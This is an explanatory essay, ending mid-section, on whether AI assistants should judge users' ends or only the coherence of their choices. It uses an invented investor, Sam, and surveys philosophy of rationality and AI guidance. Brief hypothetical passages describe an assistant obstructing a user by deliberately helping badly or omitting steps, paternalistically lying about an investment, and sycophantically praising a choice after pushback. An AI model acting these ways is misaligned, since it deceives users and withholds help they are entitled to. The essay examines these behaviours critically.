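# Should AI assistants judge users' ends or only the coherence of their choices?

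## The question, an example and the terms

AI assistants are programs, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People ask them for code and summaries, but also for advice on whether to quit a job, end a relationship or risk their savings. To give that advice, an assistant can ask whether the choice fits what the person says they want, or whether what they want is worth wanting. Philosophers have argued since at least David Hume, in the eighteenth century, over whether the second question makes sense. Companies that train assistants have to decide whether their assistants should ask it.

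### Sam's savings

In an invented example, Sam has saved $40,000 for a deposit on a house he wants to buy within five years. He asks an assistant about putting all of it into a new venture that has a 10% chance of paying him $200,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The assistant replies that this conflicts with his goal, since he would have a 90% chance of ending up with no deposit. Sam answers that he no longer cares about the house and wants a chance to get rich.

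The assistant's objection depended on Sam wanting the house. He has now dropped that goal, so his choice fits his stated values. Does the assistant still have any grounds to object?

The assistant could start with the arithmetic. The venture has a 10% chance of paying $200,000, so its average payout is $20,000, half of what Sam would put in. Roulette would give him a better chance of a larger sum. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a bet on six numbers pays five to one, so $40,000 would have about a 16% chance of becoming $240,000. That comparison matters to anyone who wants to be rich, whether or not he values owning a house. The assistant could also ask what Sam wants the money for. If he wants security, the venture is a poor way to get it, because he has a 90% chance of losing his savings.

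But suppose Sam has answers. He understands the odds, he would rather back a business than bet on a roulette wheel, and he knows of no better business that would take his money. He wants to be rich for its own sake, not for security or anything else. The assistant now has no fact to correct and no conflict to point out, so any objection it still has must be to what Sam wants.

The conversation has included three kinds of assessment. Judging Sam's means is asking whether the venture is likely to get him what he wants, and the roulette comparison is an assessment of this kind. Judging coherence is asking whether his beliefs, aims and intentions fit together, whatever they are about. An end is something a person wants for its own sake, so judging Sam's ends is asking whether wealth is worth wanting in the way he wants it, and worth what he is ready to give up for it.

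A plan can be coherent and still be a poor means to its end. The two faults are easy to confuse because a bad plan often involves a clash of aims. But if Sam wrongly believed that the venture had a 90% chance of success, his plan could cohere perfectly with his beliefs and still be a poor means to getting rich, because that belief was mistaken.

Requests for this sort of advice are a small share of what people bring to assistants, but assistants receive a very large number of requests. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 of these, or roughly 6%, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, rather than for facts or general opinions. Of those, 27%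 were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Sam's question would fall under personal finance, which on these figures makes up about one Claude conversation in 150.

The 6% overstates how often an assistant meets a problem like Sam's, because it includes parents who ask how to care for an infant, and nobody would question their end. The sample also covers only Claude's users, and Anthropic does not consider them representative of the population.

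### Forming, voicing and acting on a judgment

"Should an assistant judge Sam's ends?" can mean at least three things, and people who answer yes and no are sometimes answering different questions.

An assistant can form an assessment and keep it to itself. Some assessment is hard to avoid, because even a factual reply requires choosing which facts matter. The assistant can also voice its assessment by telling Sam that it thinks a one-in-ten chance of wealth is not worth his savings. Or it can act on the assessment by refusing or obstructing. For example, it might decline to help with the investment forms, help badly on purpose, or leave out a step that Sam needs.

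Most of the dispute is about whether the assistant should voice its assessment. A silent assessment doesn't affect Sam unless it affects the reply. There is little obvious reason to obstruct an adult who is putting his own money into a legal investment. Obstruction would also achieve little if he can make the transfer from his banking app, unless the assistant is the one making the transfer.

Written guidance for models already separates voicing a judgement from acting on it. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification of their behaviour, contains a principle that when a request carries risks the person may not have considered, the model should "make those risks clear and then respect their choice". This settles what an assistant should do about the 90% chance of losing everything. It is less clear what the assistant should do after Sam's second message, when he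 has considered the risk and accepted it. Under the same principle, the model should give "honest advice rather than lecturing, moralizing, or hedging", but an honest opinion of what Sam wants could count as advice or as moralizing, depending on the reader.

Voicing also comes in degrees. An assistant might state a doubt once, when Sam has asked for its view, or repeat it in every message until he gives up. Repeating it like that is close to obstruction, even though the assistant is only talking.

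### The terms

Philosophers have names for the two standards. Structural rationality is having coherent attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on a bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. Something has gone wrong there, and an observer can see it without having any opinion about groceries. Sam would have been in a similar position if he had kept the house as his goal, believed that he had to hold on to his savings to buy it, and intended to gamble them anyway. (Whether coherence would then require him to drop the gamble in particular, or only to change one attitude or another, is a dispute about the scope of rational requirements.)

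Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against having certain ends. The encyclopedia's example is a person much like Sam, who gambles their life savings on a horse race. People who call that irrational normally mean that there are strong reasons against it, and the gambler's attitudes may still be coherent. The main philosophical theories disagree about whether such reasons can apply to someone who does not care about them. On a Humean account, all of a person's reasons depend on their desires or concerns, while on a substantive account some do not, so an end can itself be mistaken.

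The standards also require different information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an observer needs to know a good deal about someone's prospects and costs to say whether they have good reason to go to medical school. An observer needs to know only the person's attitudes to see that they are incoherent if they intend to go, believe that going requires an entrance exam, and don't intend to sit it. An assistant talking to Sam may know nothing about his income, his debts or who depends on him, so his reasons are much harder to judge than his coherence. Its information about his coherence is also limited, because it knows his attitudes only through what he types, and he announced the new one immediately after hearing an objection to the old one.

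Some philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. They do not deny that there can be decisive reasons against betting one's savings on a horse, but they would describe the mistake in other words. Much of this disagreement is therefore about labels, and it does not settle what an assistant should say. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, keep the two standards apart and argue that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind. They think the most promising account of substantive rationality uses reasons relative to a person's evidence. If that is right, a lucky win would not show that Sam had chosen well, because his choice should be judged by the evidence he had when he made it.

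Paternalism is overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good without their consent. An assistant would be acting paternalistically if, to protect Sam's savings, it falsely told him that the venture had closed to new investors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it lacks their consent, and its only motive is a belief that it will do them good. Lying is a clear interference, and so is withholding information that the person has a right to. Giving a frank opinion fits the definition much less easily when the person has asked for one. But Sam asked about an investment, and it is not obvious that he was also asking whether being rich is worth wanting.

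The entry also draws a distinction close to the one between means and ends. A weak paternalist would interfere only with means that are likely to defeat the person's own ends, for instance by making someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist would also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he really does prefer the wind in his hair, because they think the preference itself is mistaken. Both views are about interference, so someone could reject strong paternalism and still think that an assistant may tell Sam what it thinks of his ends, as long as it leaves the decision to him.

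Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise a user more than is warranted. One of Anthropic's examples is a model that calls an expensive purchase "a great investment in yourself". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that involves inaccurate or harmful information. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) does not require a factual error. It counts a reply as sycophantic when the user gives a cue (such as a belief, a preference or an objection to the last answer), the reply shifts towards that cue, and the shift compromises honesty or independent judgment. A shift in response to new evidence does not count.

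Sam's second message is pushback, meaning a user's objection to the assistant's assessment, but it also contains new information, which is that he has a different goal. The assistant updates properly if it stops saying "this conflicts with your plan to buy a house." If it goes on to call the venture a smart way to get rich, it has given way, because nothing Sam said improved the odds. A middle course is to say only that his choice is consistent with his values, which is accurate, at least for the values he has stated. Whether that reply leaves out something he should have heard depends on whether there was anything to say about his ends.

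Alignment, in the loosest sense, is getting an AI system to act as it should. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some of the more specific definitions in the literature are incompatible, and much current research simply uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Bengio and colleagues define alignment in terms of human intentions, values or norms, and add that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An assistant that helped Sam exactly as he wished could therefore be aligned with Sam but misaligned with the company that built it.

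The alignment target is whatever an assistant is supposed to be faithful to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six candidates, which soon diverge in Sam's case.

| Target | What it would mean for Sam |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Do what he literally asks |
| Expressed intentions | Help him get the shot at wealth that he means to have |
| Revealed preferences | Go by his behaviour, which includes saving $40,000 for a house |
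| Informed preferences | Go by what he would want if he were rational and informed |
| Interest or well-being | Do what is best for him, objectively speaking |
| Values | Do what is morally right, as he or his society defines it |

Gabriel prefers to combine these under principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. Developers are also moving beyond the first row. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, OpenAI says it wants its models to understand human intentions and values as well as the instructions they receive. That leaves open what a model should do when a user's values are themselves in doubt.

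### Three positions

On the coherence-only view, an assistant should correct Sam's factual mistakes and point out conflicts among his aims, but leave the aims to him. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view when it treats values as something "each person must discover for themselves". On the view that assistants should judge ends, the assistant should also tell Sam when what he wants is not worth wanting, or not worth what he will have to give up for it, even if his attitudes cohere. On the third view, the standard is reflective endorsement, so the assistant should judge Sam's choice by what he would approve of if he were better informed and thinking carefully.

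## Wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements of rationality

If Sam kept the house as his goal and gambled the deposit, his attitudes would be incoherent, but philosophers disagree about what rationality would require of him. Some think it would require him to intend to keep his savings. Others think it would require only that he not combine the goal of the house with the gamble, so he could meet the requirement equally well by giving up the goal.

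The disagreement is about where the word "requires" belongs in a sentence. Its position affects how much an assistant tells Sam when it says that his choice fits his values.

### The two forms of the means-end requirement

The standard test case is the means-end requirement, a demand that people intend whatever they believe is necessary for their ends. If E is an end and M a means to it, the requirement has a narrow-scope form and a wide-scope form:

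On the narrow-scope reading, if you intend E and believe M is necessary for E, then rationality requires you to intend M. On the wide-scope reading, rationality requires that, if you intend E and believe M is necessary for E, you intend M.

The difference is easier to see with I for "you intend", B for "you believe" and R for "rationality requires":

> Narrow: (I(E) and B(M is necessary for E)) → R(I(M))
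>
> Wide: R((I(E) and B(M is necessary for E)) → I(M))

Scope is the part of the sentence that R applies to. In the narrow form, R applies only to the intention to take the means, and in the wide form it applies to the whole conditional. The arrow is the "if" of elementary logic, so the conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A person therefore violates the wide requirement only by intending the end, believing that the means is necessary, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the wide form can be stated without an "if", as a ban on that combination.

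In conversation with Sam, the narrow form would be "You mean to buy the house and you think you need your savings for it, so keep your savings." The wide form would be "Don't plan to spend your savings on something else while you mean to buy the house and think you need them for it." The wide form gives him three ways to comply: he can keep his savings, give up on buying the house, or stop believing that he needs the savings to buy it. As long as he holds on to the end and the belief, he can comply with the narrow form only by keeping his savings.

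When Sam gave up the house in the original conversation, he met the requirement on the wide form, whereas on the narrow form it stopped applying to him. Schroeder (2013), in *Scope for Rational Autonomy*, defends the narrow form and calls this escaping a rule rather than complying with it. He uses the example of a New Jersey law that forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A driver who leaves the pump alone complies with the law, a driver who uses it violates the law, and someone in New Jersey who doesn't drive escapes it. Sam is like a driver who hears about the law and sells his car. He is no longer irrational on either form. The two sides disagree about which rule of rationality a person has broken, but Schroeder stresses that they agree about when someone has broken one.

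The two forms differ more sharply over Sam's new end. He now intends to get rich. Suppose he believes that the venture is his only chance. The narrow form then implies that rationality requires him to intend to invest. The wide form implies only that he should not combine that end and belief with leaving his money in the bank, so he could comply just as well by giving up on getting rich.

### Terrible ends and bootstrapping

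Someone wants to poison a wealthy aunt who has left them all her money. It sounds true that if they want to poison her, they ought to use cyanide. Since they do want to poison her, it seems to follow that they ought to give her cyanide, which is plainly false. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* uses this case to introduce the bootstrapping problem, in which a person seems to make a terrible act right, or at least to create a reason for it, merely by adopting a terrible end. The problem arises through detachment, which means drawing the unconditional conclusion from a conditional and the fact that its condition holds.

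John Broome answered by widening the scope of the requirement to the whole conditional. In *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)* (1999), he argued that following "normative requirements" is a large part of being rational, and that philosophers had confused these requirements with reasons. In the aunt's case, the poisoner ought to make it true that (if they want to poison her, they use cyanide). It doesn't follow from this and their wanting to poison her that they ought to use cyanide, because they can also satisfy the requirement by no longer wanting to poison her.

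Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011) compares the blocked inference to one about a cat. Necessarily, a mat with a cat on it has something on it. But even when the cat is there, it doesn't follow that the mat had to have something on it, since the cat could have slept elsewhere. Detaching a conclusion from the wide-scope form would require an extra principle, which most participants in the debate reject: if p is true, and rationality requires that if p then q, then rationality requires q.

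The narrow form permits detachment, but it yields only a conclusion about what rationality requires. Reaching a conclusion about what someone has reason to do takes a further premise. Fink's *The Property of Rationality* spells out the argument as applied to a related requirement, that people intend what they believe they ought to do. On the narrow form, if you believe you ought to do something, rationality requires you to intend it. If you also have a reason to do whatever rationality requires of you, then believing that you ought to do something is enough to give you a reason to intend it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an environmental activist named Ava has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. The two premises imply that her belief gives her a reason to intend to do so, which is hard to accept.

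A defender of the narrow form can therefore keep it and deny that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Jonathan Way still finds the narrow form implausible. He argues in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* that when the end is obviously crazy, intending to take the means would itself be irrational, so it is odd to hold that rationality requires that intention.

A weaker version of the narrow-scope requirement is that an end gives a person some reason to take the means. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, considers someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster, believes that this requires standing in line, and does not intend to stand in line. Perhaps they ought not to be at the fair at all, so it may be false that they ought to stand in line. It is easier to believe that they have some reason to. But people often disregard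 some of their reasons without being irrational, so the weaker claim does not explain what is wrong with this person. It also still makes reasons too easy to acquire. In Rippon's example, someone who adopts the bizarre intention of filling their stomach with any liquid would acquire a reason to drink a glass of petrol.

The wide form has a bootstrapping problem of its own if people ought to comply with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. If he cannot give up either attitude, he can become coherent only by intending to kill the rival. So if he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the only available means to what they ought to do, he ought to intend the killing. Michael Bratman replied that the reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern oneself,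 and that a person who can't revise an end has no such reason to be coherent, because he is no longer governing himself in that respect. But as John Brunero objected, someone who doesn't know that he is stuck with an end might deliberate carefully and decide on the means, which looks like self-government.

Joseph Raz thought the problem arises even when people can change their ends. On his principle, anyone with a reason to bring about "either P or Q" has a reason to bring about each. So if the poisoner has a reason either to drop the plan or to use cyanide, the poisoner has a reason to use cyanide. Broome answered with a counterexample. A hungry person could end his hunger by eating a sandwich or by killing himself, and on Raz's principle he has a reason to do each. Raz accepted this result, and some of his defenders add that the second reason is so heavily outweighed that nobody would mention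 it. But that defence undermines the original objection, because a supporter of the wide-scope form could say the same about the poisoner's reason to use cyanide. Rippon thinks Raz's principle rests on a misunderstanding of what it means to have a reason to do one thing or another.

### Is dropping the end as good as taking the means?

The main objection to the wide-scope form is that it treats both ways of becoming coherent alike. Someone who believes they ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it can become coherent by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Schroeder called dropping the belief rationalization when a person does it because they aren't going to act on the belief anyway. He objected that the wide-scope form treats rationalization the same as following one's conscience.

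The means-end requirement raises similar worries. Someone who takes the means because they are set on the end is resolute, while someone who drops the end because they aren't going to take the means seems irresolute. Giving up the belief that the means is necessary looks even worse. Sam would satisfy the wide-scope requirement if he kept both his goal of buying a house and his plan to gamble, and talked himself into believing that a bank would lend him the full price without a deposit.

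Way accepts that these responses to incoherence differ but denies that the wide-scope requirement has to explain the difference. On his view, rational people must avoid incoherence and also hold and revise their attitudes on an appropriate basis. Believing that you ought to do something is an appropriate basis for intending to do it, but believing that you won't do it is not an appropriate basis for concluding that you needn't, since people often fail to do what they ought to do. Brunero and Broome also defend the wide-scope requirement by distinguishing coherence from holding attitudes on an appropriate basis.

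Schroeder anticipated this kind of reply. If another principle forbids Ava to change her belief about what she ought to do, she can resolve the conflict only by forming the intention, so the wide-scope requirement becomes a narrow-scope one. Way's principle avoids this problem because it forbids Ava to change her mind only when she does so for the wrong reason. The wide-scope requirement is still needed, because people can be irrational without holding any attitude on a bad basis. This may be true of someone who knows they should see a doctor but doesn't intend to go, and who therefore violates the wide-scope requirement.

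Niko Kolodny put the asymmetry differently, proposing that a requirement is wide-scope only if a person could reason their way out of the conflict in either direction. Reasoning has to start from an attitude, and lacking an intention is not an attitude. So a person can reason from the belief that they ought to go to an intention to go, but not from lacking that intention to giving up the belief. Way replies that this test is too demanding. The person who should see the doctor may know that they should, and the requirement can't depend on their being able to give up that knowledge rationally.

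Way's point about basing also applies to Sam, who dropped the house as soon as he heard the objection. The objection may have made him notice that he had only ever wanted a house because his parents expected it, or he may have dropped the house because he was going to invest anyway. His attitudes are equally coherent in both cases, but the basis is better in the first. The charge of rationalization is weaker against ends than against beliefs, since a person who finds that he is never going to train can sensibly give up on a marathon. Still, an assistant could ask Sam what changed his mind without taking any view on whether houses or riches are worth wanting.

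### States and processes

Kolodny thinks much of the argument about scope has been about the wrong thing. A state requirement bans a certain combination of attitudes, while a process requirement governs how a person forms, keeps or revises attitudes over time. He gives the example of a bolt of lightning that removes one of a person's two inconsistent beliefs. The person ends up in a coherent state, but the change was not rational.

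Kolodny argues that if the requirements govern only states, the dispute about scope is sterile, because both forms rule out the same combinations of states. Fink disagrees, arguing that someone can be fully rational under one form but not the other if there are requirements about other requirements, such as one against intending something that you know will lead you to have a forbidden attitude. But these cases are unusual and would rarely matter to someone asking for advice.

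Kolodny suspects that both sides had processes in mind, and he thinks that some process requirements are narrow-scope. On his view, a person who believes that they ought to act should move from that belief to the intention to act. Way replies that a process requirement can also be wide-scope if it requires the person to form the intention or drop the belief, and leaves other principles to determine what the person may base that change on.

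Wide-scope requirements are harder to state when they govern how attitudes change over time. Suppose rationality requires that either you don't believe on Monday that you ought to see a doctor, or you intend on Tuesday to see one. If you did believe it on Monday, then by Tuesday you can comply only by forming the intention, so the wide-scope requirement works like a narrow-scope one. Defenders of the wide-scope view have proposed other versions, but philosophers still dispute whether any of them preserves every way of complying.

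Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, argues that each side is partly right. Moving from incoherence to coherence is always structurally rational, and in some cases how a person gets there also matters. This fits Sam's conversation fairly well. An assistant can compare his two messages and see that the conflict is gone, but it would have to ask him how he resolved it.

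### Why be coherent?

Kolodny also asked why anyone should be rational in the sense of being coherent. The question arises because a poisoner seems no better for being coherent. It doesn't arise for substantive rationality, since nobody needs a further reason to do what they already have most reason to do.

One answer is that coherence is useful. Way, who finds Kolodny's criticisms convincing, points out that it isn't useful every time, since people can coherently intend things they ought not to do. A general habit of coherence may be useful over a lifetime, but a reason to have a habit isn't a reason to exercise it on every occasion. Another answer is that people count as having intentions only if they are disposed to take the means to them. That too supports only a disposition, because people sometimes fail to take the means. Coherence might instead be worth having for its own sake, but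 Kolodny found it "outlandish" to rank psychic tidiness with pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

Benjamin Kiesewetter makes the more practical point that people who keep intentions they won't carry out tend to waste resources. If Sam kept paying for house surveys while his deposit was in the venture, he would be wasting money. That is a good reason for Sam to sort out his plans, but it counts against waste rather than incoherence as such.

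Kolodny concluded that there is no general reason to comply with rational requirements. To explain why there seems to be one, he proposed that rationality requires you to have an attitude when you believe you have conclusive reason to have it. The requirement then always looks like a reason to the person it applies to. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that this explanation fails. First, people also criticise others as irrational, and the other person's beliefs about reasons don't make the requirement look like a reason to the critic. Second, Sam could intend the house and fail to intend the means without having any belief about his reasons.

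Raz went further in "The Myth of Instrumental Rationality". He held that people have reason to take the means only to ends that they have undefeated reason to pursue, so merely having an end gives no reason to take the means to it. Rippon objects that this leaves out the difference between being clever and being obtuse. A poisoner who intends to kill but never gets round to buying the poison is less dangerous than one who buys it, but seems to be making a mistake that the other isn't. Raz has his own account of that mistake, but the example shows why many philosophers want to keep some standard of coherence that applies to good and bad ends alike.

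Broome keeps such a standard but doesn't claim that it gives anyone reasons. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he found no satisfactory argument that the fact that rationality requires something is a reason to do it, or even implies that there is one. He also rejected the idea that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. On this view, Sam can be irrational without having a reason to change anything.

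Alex Worsnip defends a stronger view in his book *Fitting Things Together* (2021). He treats structural and substantive rationality as equally genuine, and neither as a form of the other. He has also proposed that the common feature of incoherent attitudes is that people find them hard to keep when fully aware of what they are doing. If Sam sees clearly that the gamble would cost him the house and feels no pressure to revise his attitudes, it is doubtful that he really intends to buy the house. Weakness of will is a problem for this proposal because some people seem fully aware that they are acting against their own judgment.

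Worsnip also argues that coherence gives people reasons of the right kind. The usual example of the wrong kind is a billionaire's offer of a million dollars to anyone who intends to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize makes the intention worth having, but it doesn't count in favour of drinking the toxin. Critics suspect that coherence also gives reasons of the wrong kind, because people normally believe things on the evidence, not because those beliefs fit their other beliefs. In a joint encyclopedia entry, Worsnip and Kiesewetter, one of those critics, find serious difficulties for every position on the question.

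Schroeder answers that the rules of rationality get their authority from us. He treats them as commitments that people impose on themselves by believing and intending things, and can withdraw by changing their minds. This makes the narrow form less alarming. If someone intends to poison an aunt and believes that only cyanide will work, we can naturally say that they have committed themselves to using cyanide without encouraging them to use it.

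### What follows for advice

On the wide reading, an assistant that tells Sam "this fits your values" is reporting that it found no conflict among the attitudes he described, not recommending the choice. Sam's attitudes would also be coherent if he went back to wanting the house and kept his savings, so the assistant could truthfully say the same about the opposite choice.

On the narrow reading, the sentence can come close to meaning "so you should do it". If Sam is set on getting rich and believes that the venture is his only chance, rationality requires him to intend to invest. Likewise, if a user has already concluded "I ought to quit my job", the narrow form requires them to intend to quit. Fink notes that narrow requirements can guide people because they pick out a particular attitude, whereas wide ones leave a set of options. But in these cases the guidance depends on an end or a belief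 that the assistant has not examined.

Even on the narrow reading, the means-end requirement covers only means that the person believes are necessary. If Sam thinks he could also get rich by starting his own business, neither reading requires him to back the venture, and telling him that it fits his values does not amount to recommending it. Schroeder's version of the narrow reading is weaker still, because it would support telling Sam that he has committed himself to investing, but not that he ought to invest.

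The wide form is the better guide for an assistant, mainly because it avoids bootstrapping. An assistant that took the narrow form's requirements as advice would have to endorse whatever was necessary for any end a user had adopted. The wide form's main weakness is that it does not favor any one way of restoring coherence, such as taking the means or giving up the end. An assistant can partly make up for this by asking why a user changed their mind.

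The choice of form also affects what an assistant should say when it does find a conflict. If Sam still wants the house, the assistant can tell him that he can't coherently keep that plan, his belief about the deposit and the gamble together. If it adds "so don't invest", it has chosen for him how to resolve the conflict, and coherence alone doesn't favour that choice over giving up the house. To recommend either, the assistant needs some view of what Sam has reason to want.

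## Whether a person's ends can be mistaken

By his second message, Sam wants to be rich for its own sake, knows the odds and no longer has a conflicting goal. The Humean and substantive accounts of reasons differ on whether that end could still be a mistake. Both accounts have several versions, which differ on how much an adviser could tell him.

### Hume on reason and the passions

The Humean account is named after David Hume because of a few pages in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for both desires and emotions.

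One of Hume's arguments is that reasoning directs impulses but cannot produce them. A merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay a debt, and the arithmetic matters to him only because he wants to pay it. Learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. Since only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, and reason cannot produce one, reason cannot hold back a passion. Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

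His other argument concerns truth:

1. Only something that represents the world can conflict with truth or reason, because the conflict consists in a failure to match what it represents.
2. A passion represents nothing. Being angry is like being thirsty, or being more than five feet tall.
3. So a passion cannot itself conflict with reason.

Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads someone to choose means that will not work. Even then, he thought, the fault is in the judgment rather than the passion. Without such an error, he held, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or to choose a lesser good for oneself over a greater one. So if Sam admitted that the house would be better for him and gambled anyway, Hume would not call that contrary to reason.

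Hume's position is more permissive than the view that people should at least be coherent. He does not say in this passage that reason condemns someone who knows how to achieve an end but fails to act on that knowledge. He expected people's desires to change once they discovered a mistake, as a person stops longing for a fruit on learning that it tastes bad. Later Humeans often require coherence while still refusing to judge ends, a moderate position that John Broome has argued is unstable.

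Hume also explained why reason seems to fight with desire. Some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for reason. On this view, someone who tells Sam to "be reasonable" may only be voicing a calm preference for security.

The argument about truth is weak at its second step. If wanting something involves seeing it as good in some way, then desires do represent something, and they might represent it incorrectly.

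### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams (1979) gave the Humean account its most discussed modern form in *Internal and external reasons*. He began with the simplest version, on which people have a reason to do whatever would serve one of their desires, and showed that it is too simple. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he did, but it would be very odd to say that he had a reason to drink it. Williams concluded that a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong about what would satisfy it. People can therefore be mistaken about their own reasons, and can have reasons they don't know about.

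Williams also broadened the starting point for deliberation. A person's "subjective motivational set" includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, none of which has to be selfish. In later restatements, he held that people have a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route from this set to doing it. Such a route is a line of thought that starts from what the person already cares about, relies on no false belief, and ends with the person motivated to act.

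Such a route can involve more than finding a means to an end. Someone might work out how to satisfy two desires by timing them well, decide which of two conflicting desires matters more, or settle what would make an evening entertaining. It can also involve imagination, since a person who pictures an outcome concretely may lose the desire for it or find a new one. An assistant could ask Sam to picture the year after the venture fails, when he is still renting and has to start saving again. If he then stopped wanting the gamble, Williams could say that Sam had learned something about his reasons. Williams accepted that such thinking has no sharp limits, and that no clear line separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion.

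An external reason, by contrast, would apply to a person whatever was in that person's set. Williams took his example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. If the family still insist that there is a reason for him to join, they are claiming an external reason. Williams argued against such claims as follows:

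1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain his doing so.
2. Nothing explains an intentional action without a motive. Since Owen has none, he would have to acquire one by coming to believe that he has this reason.
3. He would have to reach that belief by deliberating correctly. If his family's moving speeches simply swept him along, that would not show that they were right.
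4. But deliberation has to start from motives he already has. If it could lead from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it could not, there is no rational way for him to get there.

Williams concluded that external reason claims are false, incoherent or a misleading way of putting something else.

Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, calls this argument "perplexingly weak" on its standard interpretations and thinks philosophers have universally misunderstood it. On the reading above, an obvious reply to its last step is that deliberating correctly might include coming to see that something is worth caring about, even if nothing the person already cared about led them to it. Williams saw no reason to believe this could happen, but his opponents think it does.

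Williams's view is less permissive in practice than it may sound. He considered a man who needs medicine but insists that he has no interest in his health. For Williams, the man has no reason to take it if he has no false beliefs and no deliberation could bring him to care. But Williams stressed that these are strong assumptions and that we seldom know them to be true. People who urge the medicine on him usually think that at some level he must want to be well. Sam's two typed messages are far too little evidence that he is indifferent to ending up with nothing.

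### Too few reasons and too many

Critics of the Humean account say that it yields too few reasons, because it gives people who do not care about morality no reason to be moral, and too many, because any desire, however foolish or vicious, would give a reason. Mark Schroeder answers both objections in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls the best and most complete book-length defence of a Humean view.

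Schroeder starts with a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Their desires explain the difference. A Humean holds that all reasons are explained the way Ronnie's is. Schroeder argues that the usual objections to this view depend on extra assumptions about how that explanation works.

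In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder (2007) begins his answer to the charge that the theory allows too few reasons by treating Ronnie's desire as a background condition. Someone has to meet certain conditions to be president of the United States, but those conditions are not part of the president. Ronnie's reason is just that there will be dancing, and his love of dancing is what makes that fact a reason for him. One fact can then be a reason for many people because of different desires. Coffee in the lounge is a reason for Susan to go there because she wants coffee, and also because she wants to talk to the philosophers who gather around it. If some fact bore on every possible desire, it would be a reason for everyone.

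The second step is that an action needs to serve a desire only very slightly for you to have a reason to do it. Suppose you want to be home by six and can take either of two equally scenic roads. If one gives you a 1% chance of getting home by then and the other gives you none, you have at least some reason to prefer the first. Schroeder thinks it is not incredibly implausible that acting morally does at least that much for nearly any desire.

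These reasons look far too weak for morality, so Schroeder's third step is to reject what he calls Proportionalism, the view that a reason's weight depends on how strong the desire is and how well the action serves it. He holds that a reason is weightier when it ought to count for more in a person's deliberation, and the strength of a desire need not determine that.

The same reply works against the objection that there would be too many reasons. Schroeder imagines an Aunt Margaret who wants above all to recreate a magazine photograph on Mars, and so would have to build a spacecraft in her backyard. He accepts that she has a reason to start building, but says it may have almost no weight. To explain why this sounds false, he tells readers that they have a reason to eat their cars. This seems absurd until he adds that a car contains their daily allowance of iron, and that this is about as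 poor as reasons get. People normally mention reasons only when they are worth considering, so a true claim about a negligible reason sounds wrong.

McPherson, in *Hypotheticalism*, objects that the second step threatens to make every consideration a reason for everyone to do everything. In some possible scenario, scratching your ear or trying to drive off a cliff gets you home on time. Schroeder also concedes that he would need to do much more to show that acting morally serves every desire.

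Even so, if Proportionalism is false, a very strong desire to be rich may give Sam only a weak reason to risk his savings. In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder (2010) describes the book as arguing for the importance of desiring the right things, and to the right degree. A Humean of this kind, who bases all reasons on desires, could still tell Sam that he cares about money too much.

### Parfit on Tuesdays and agony

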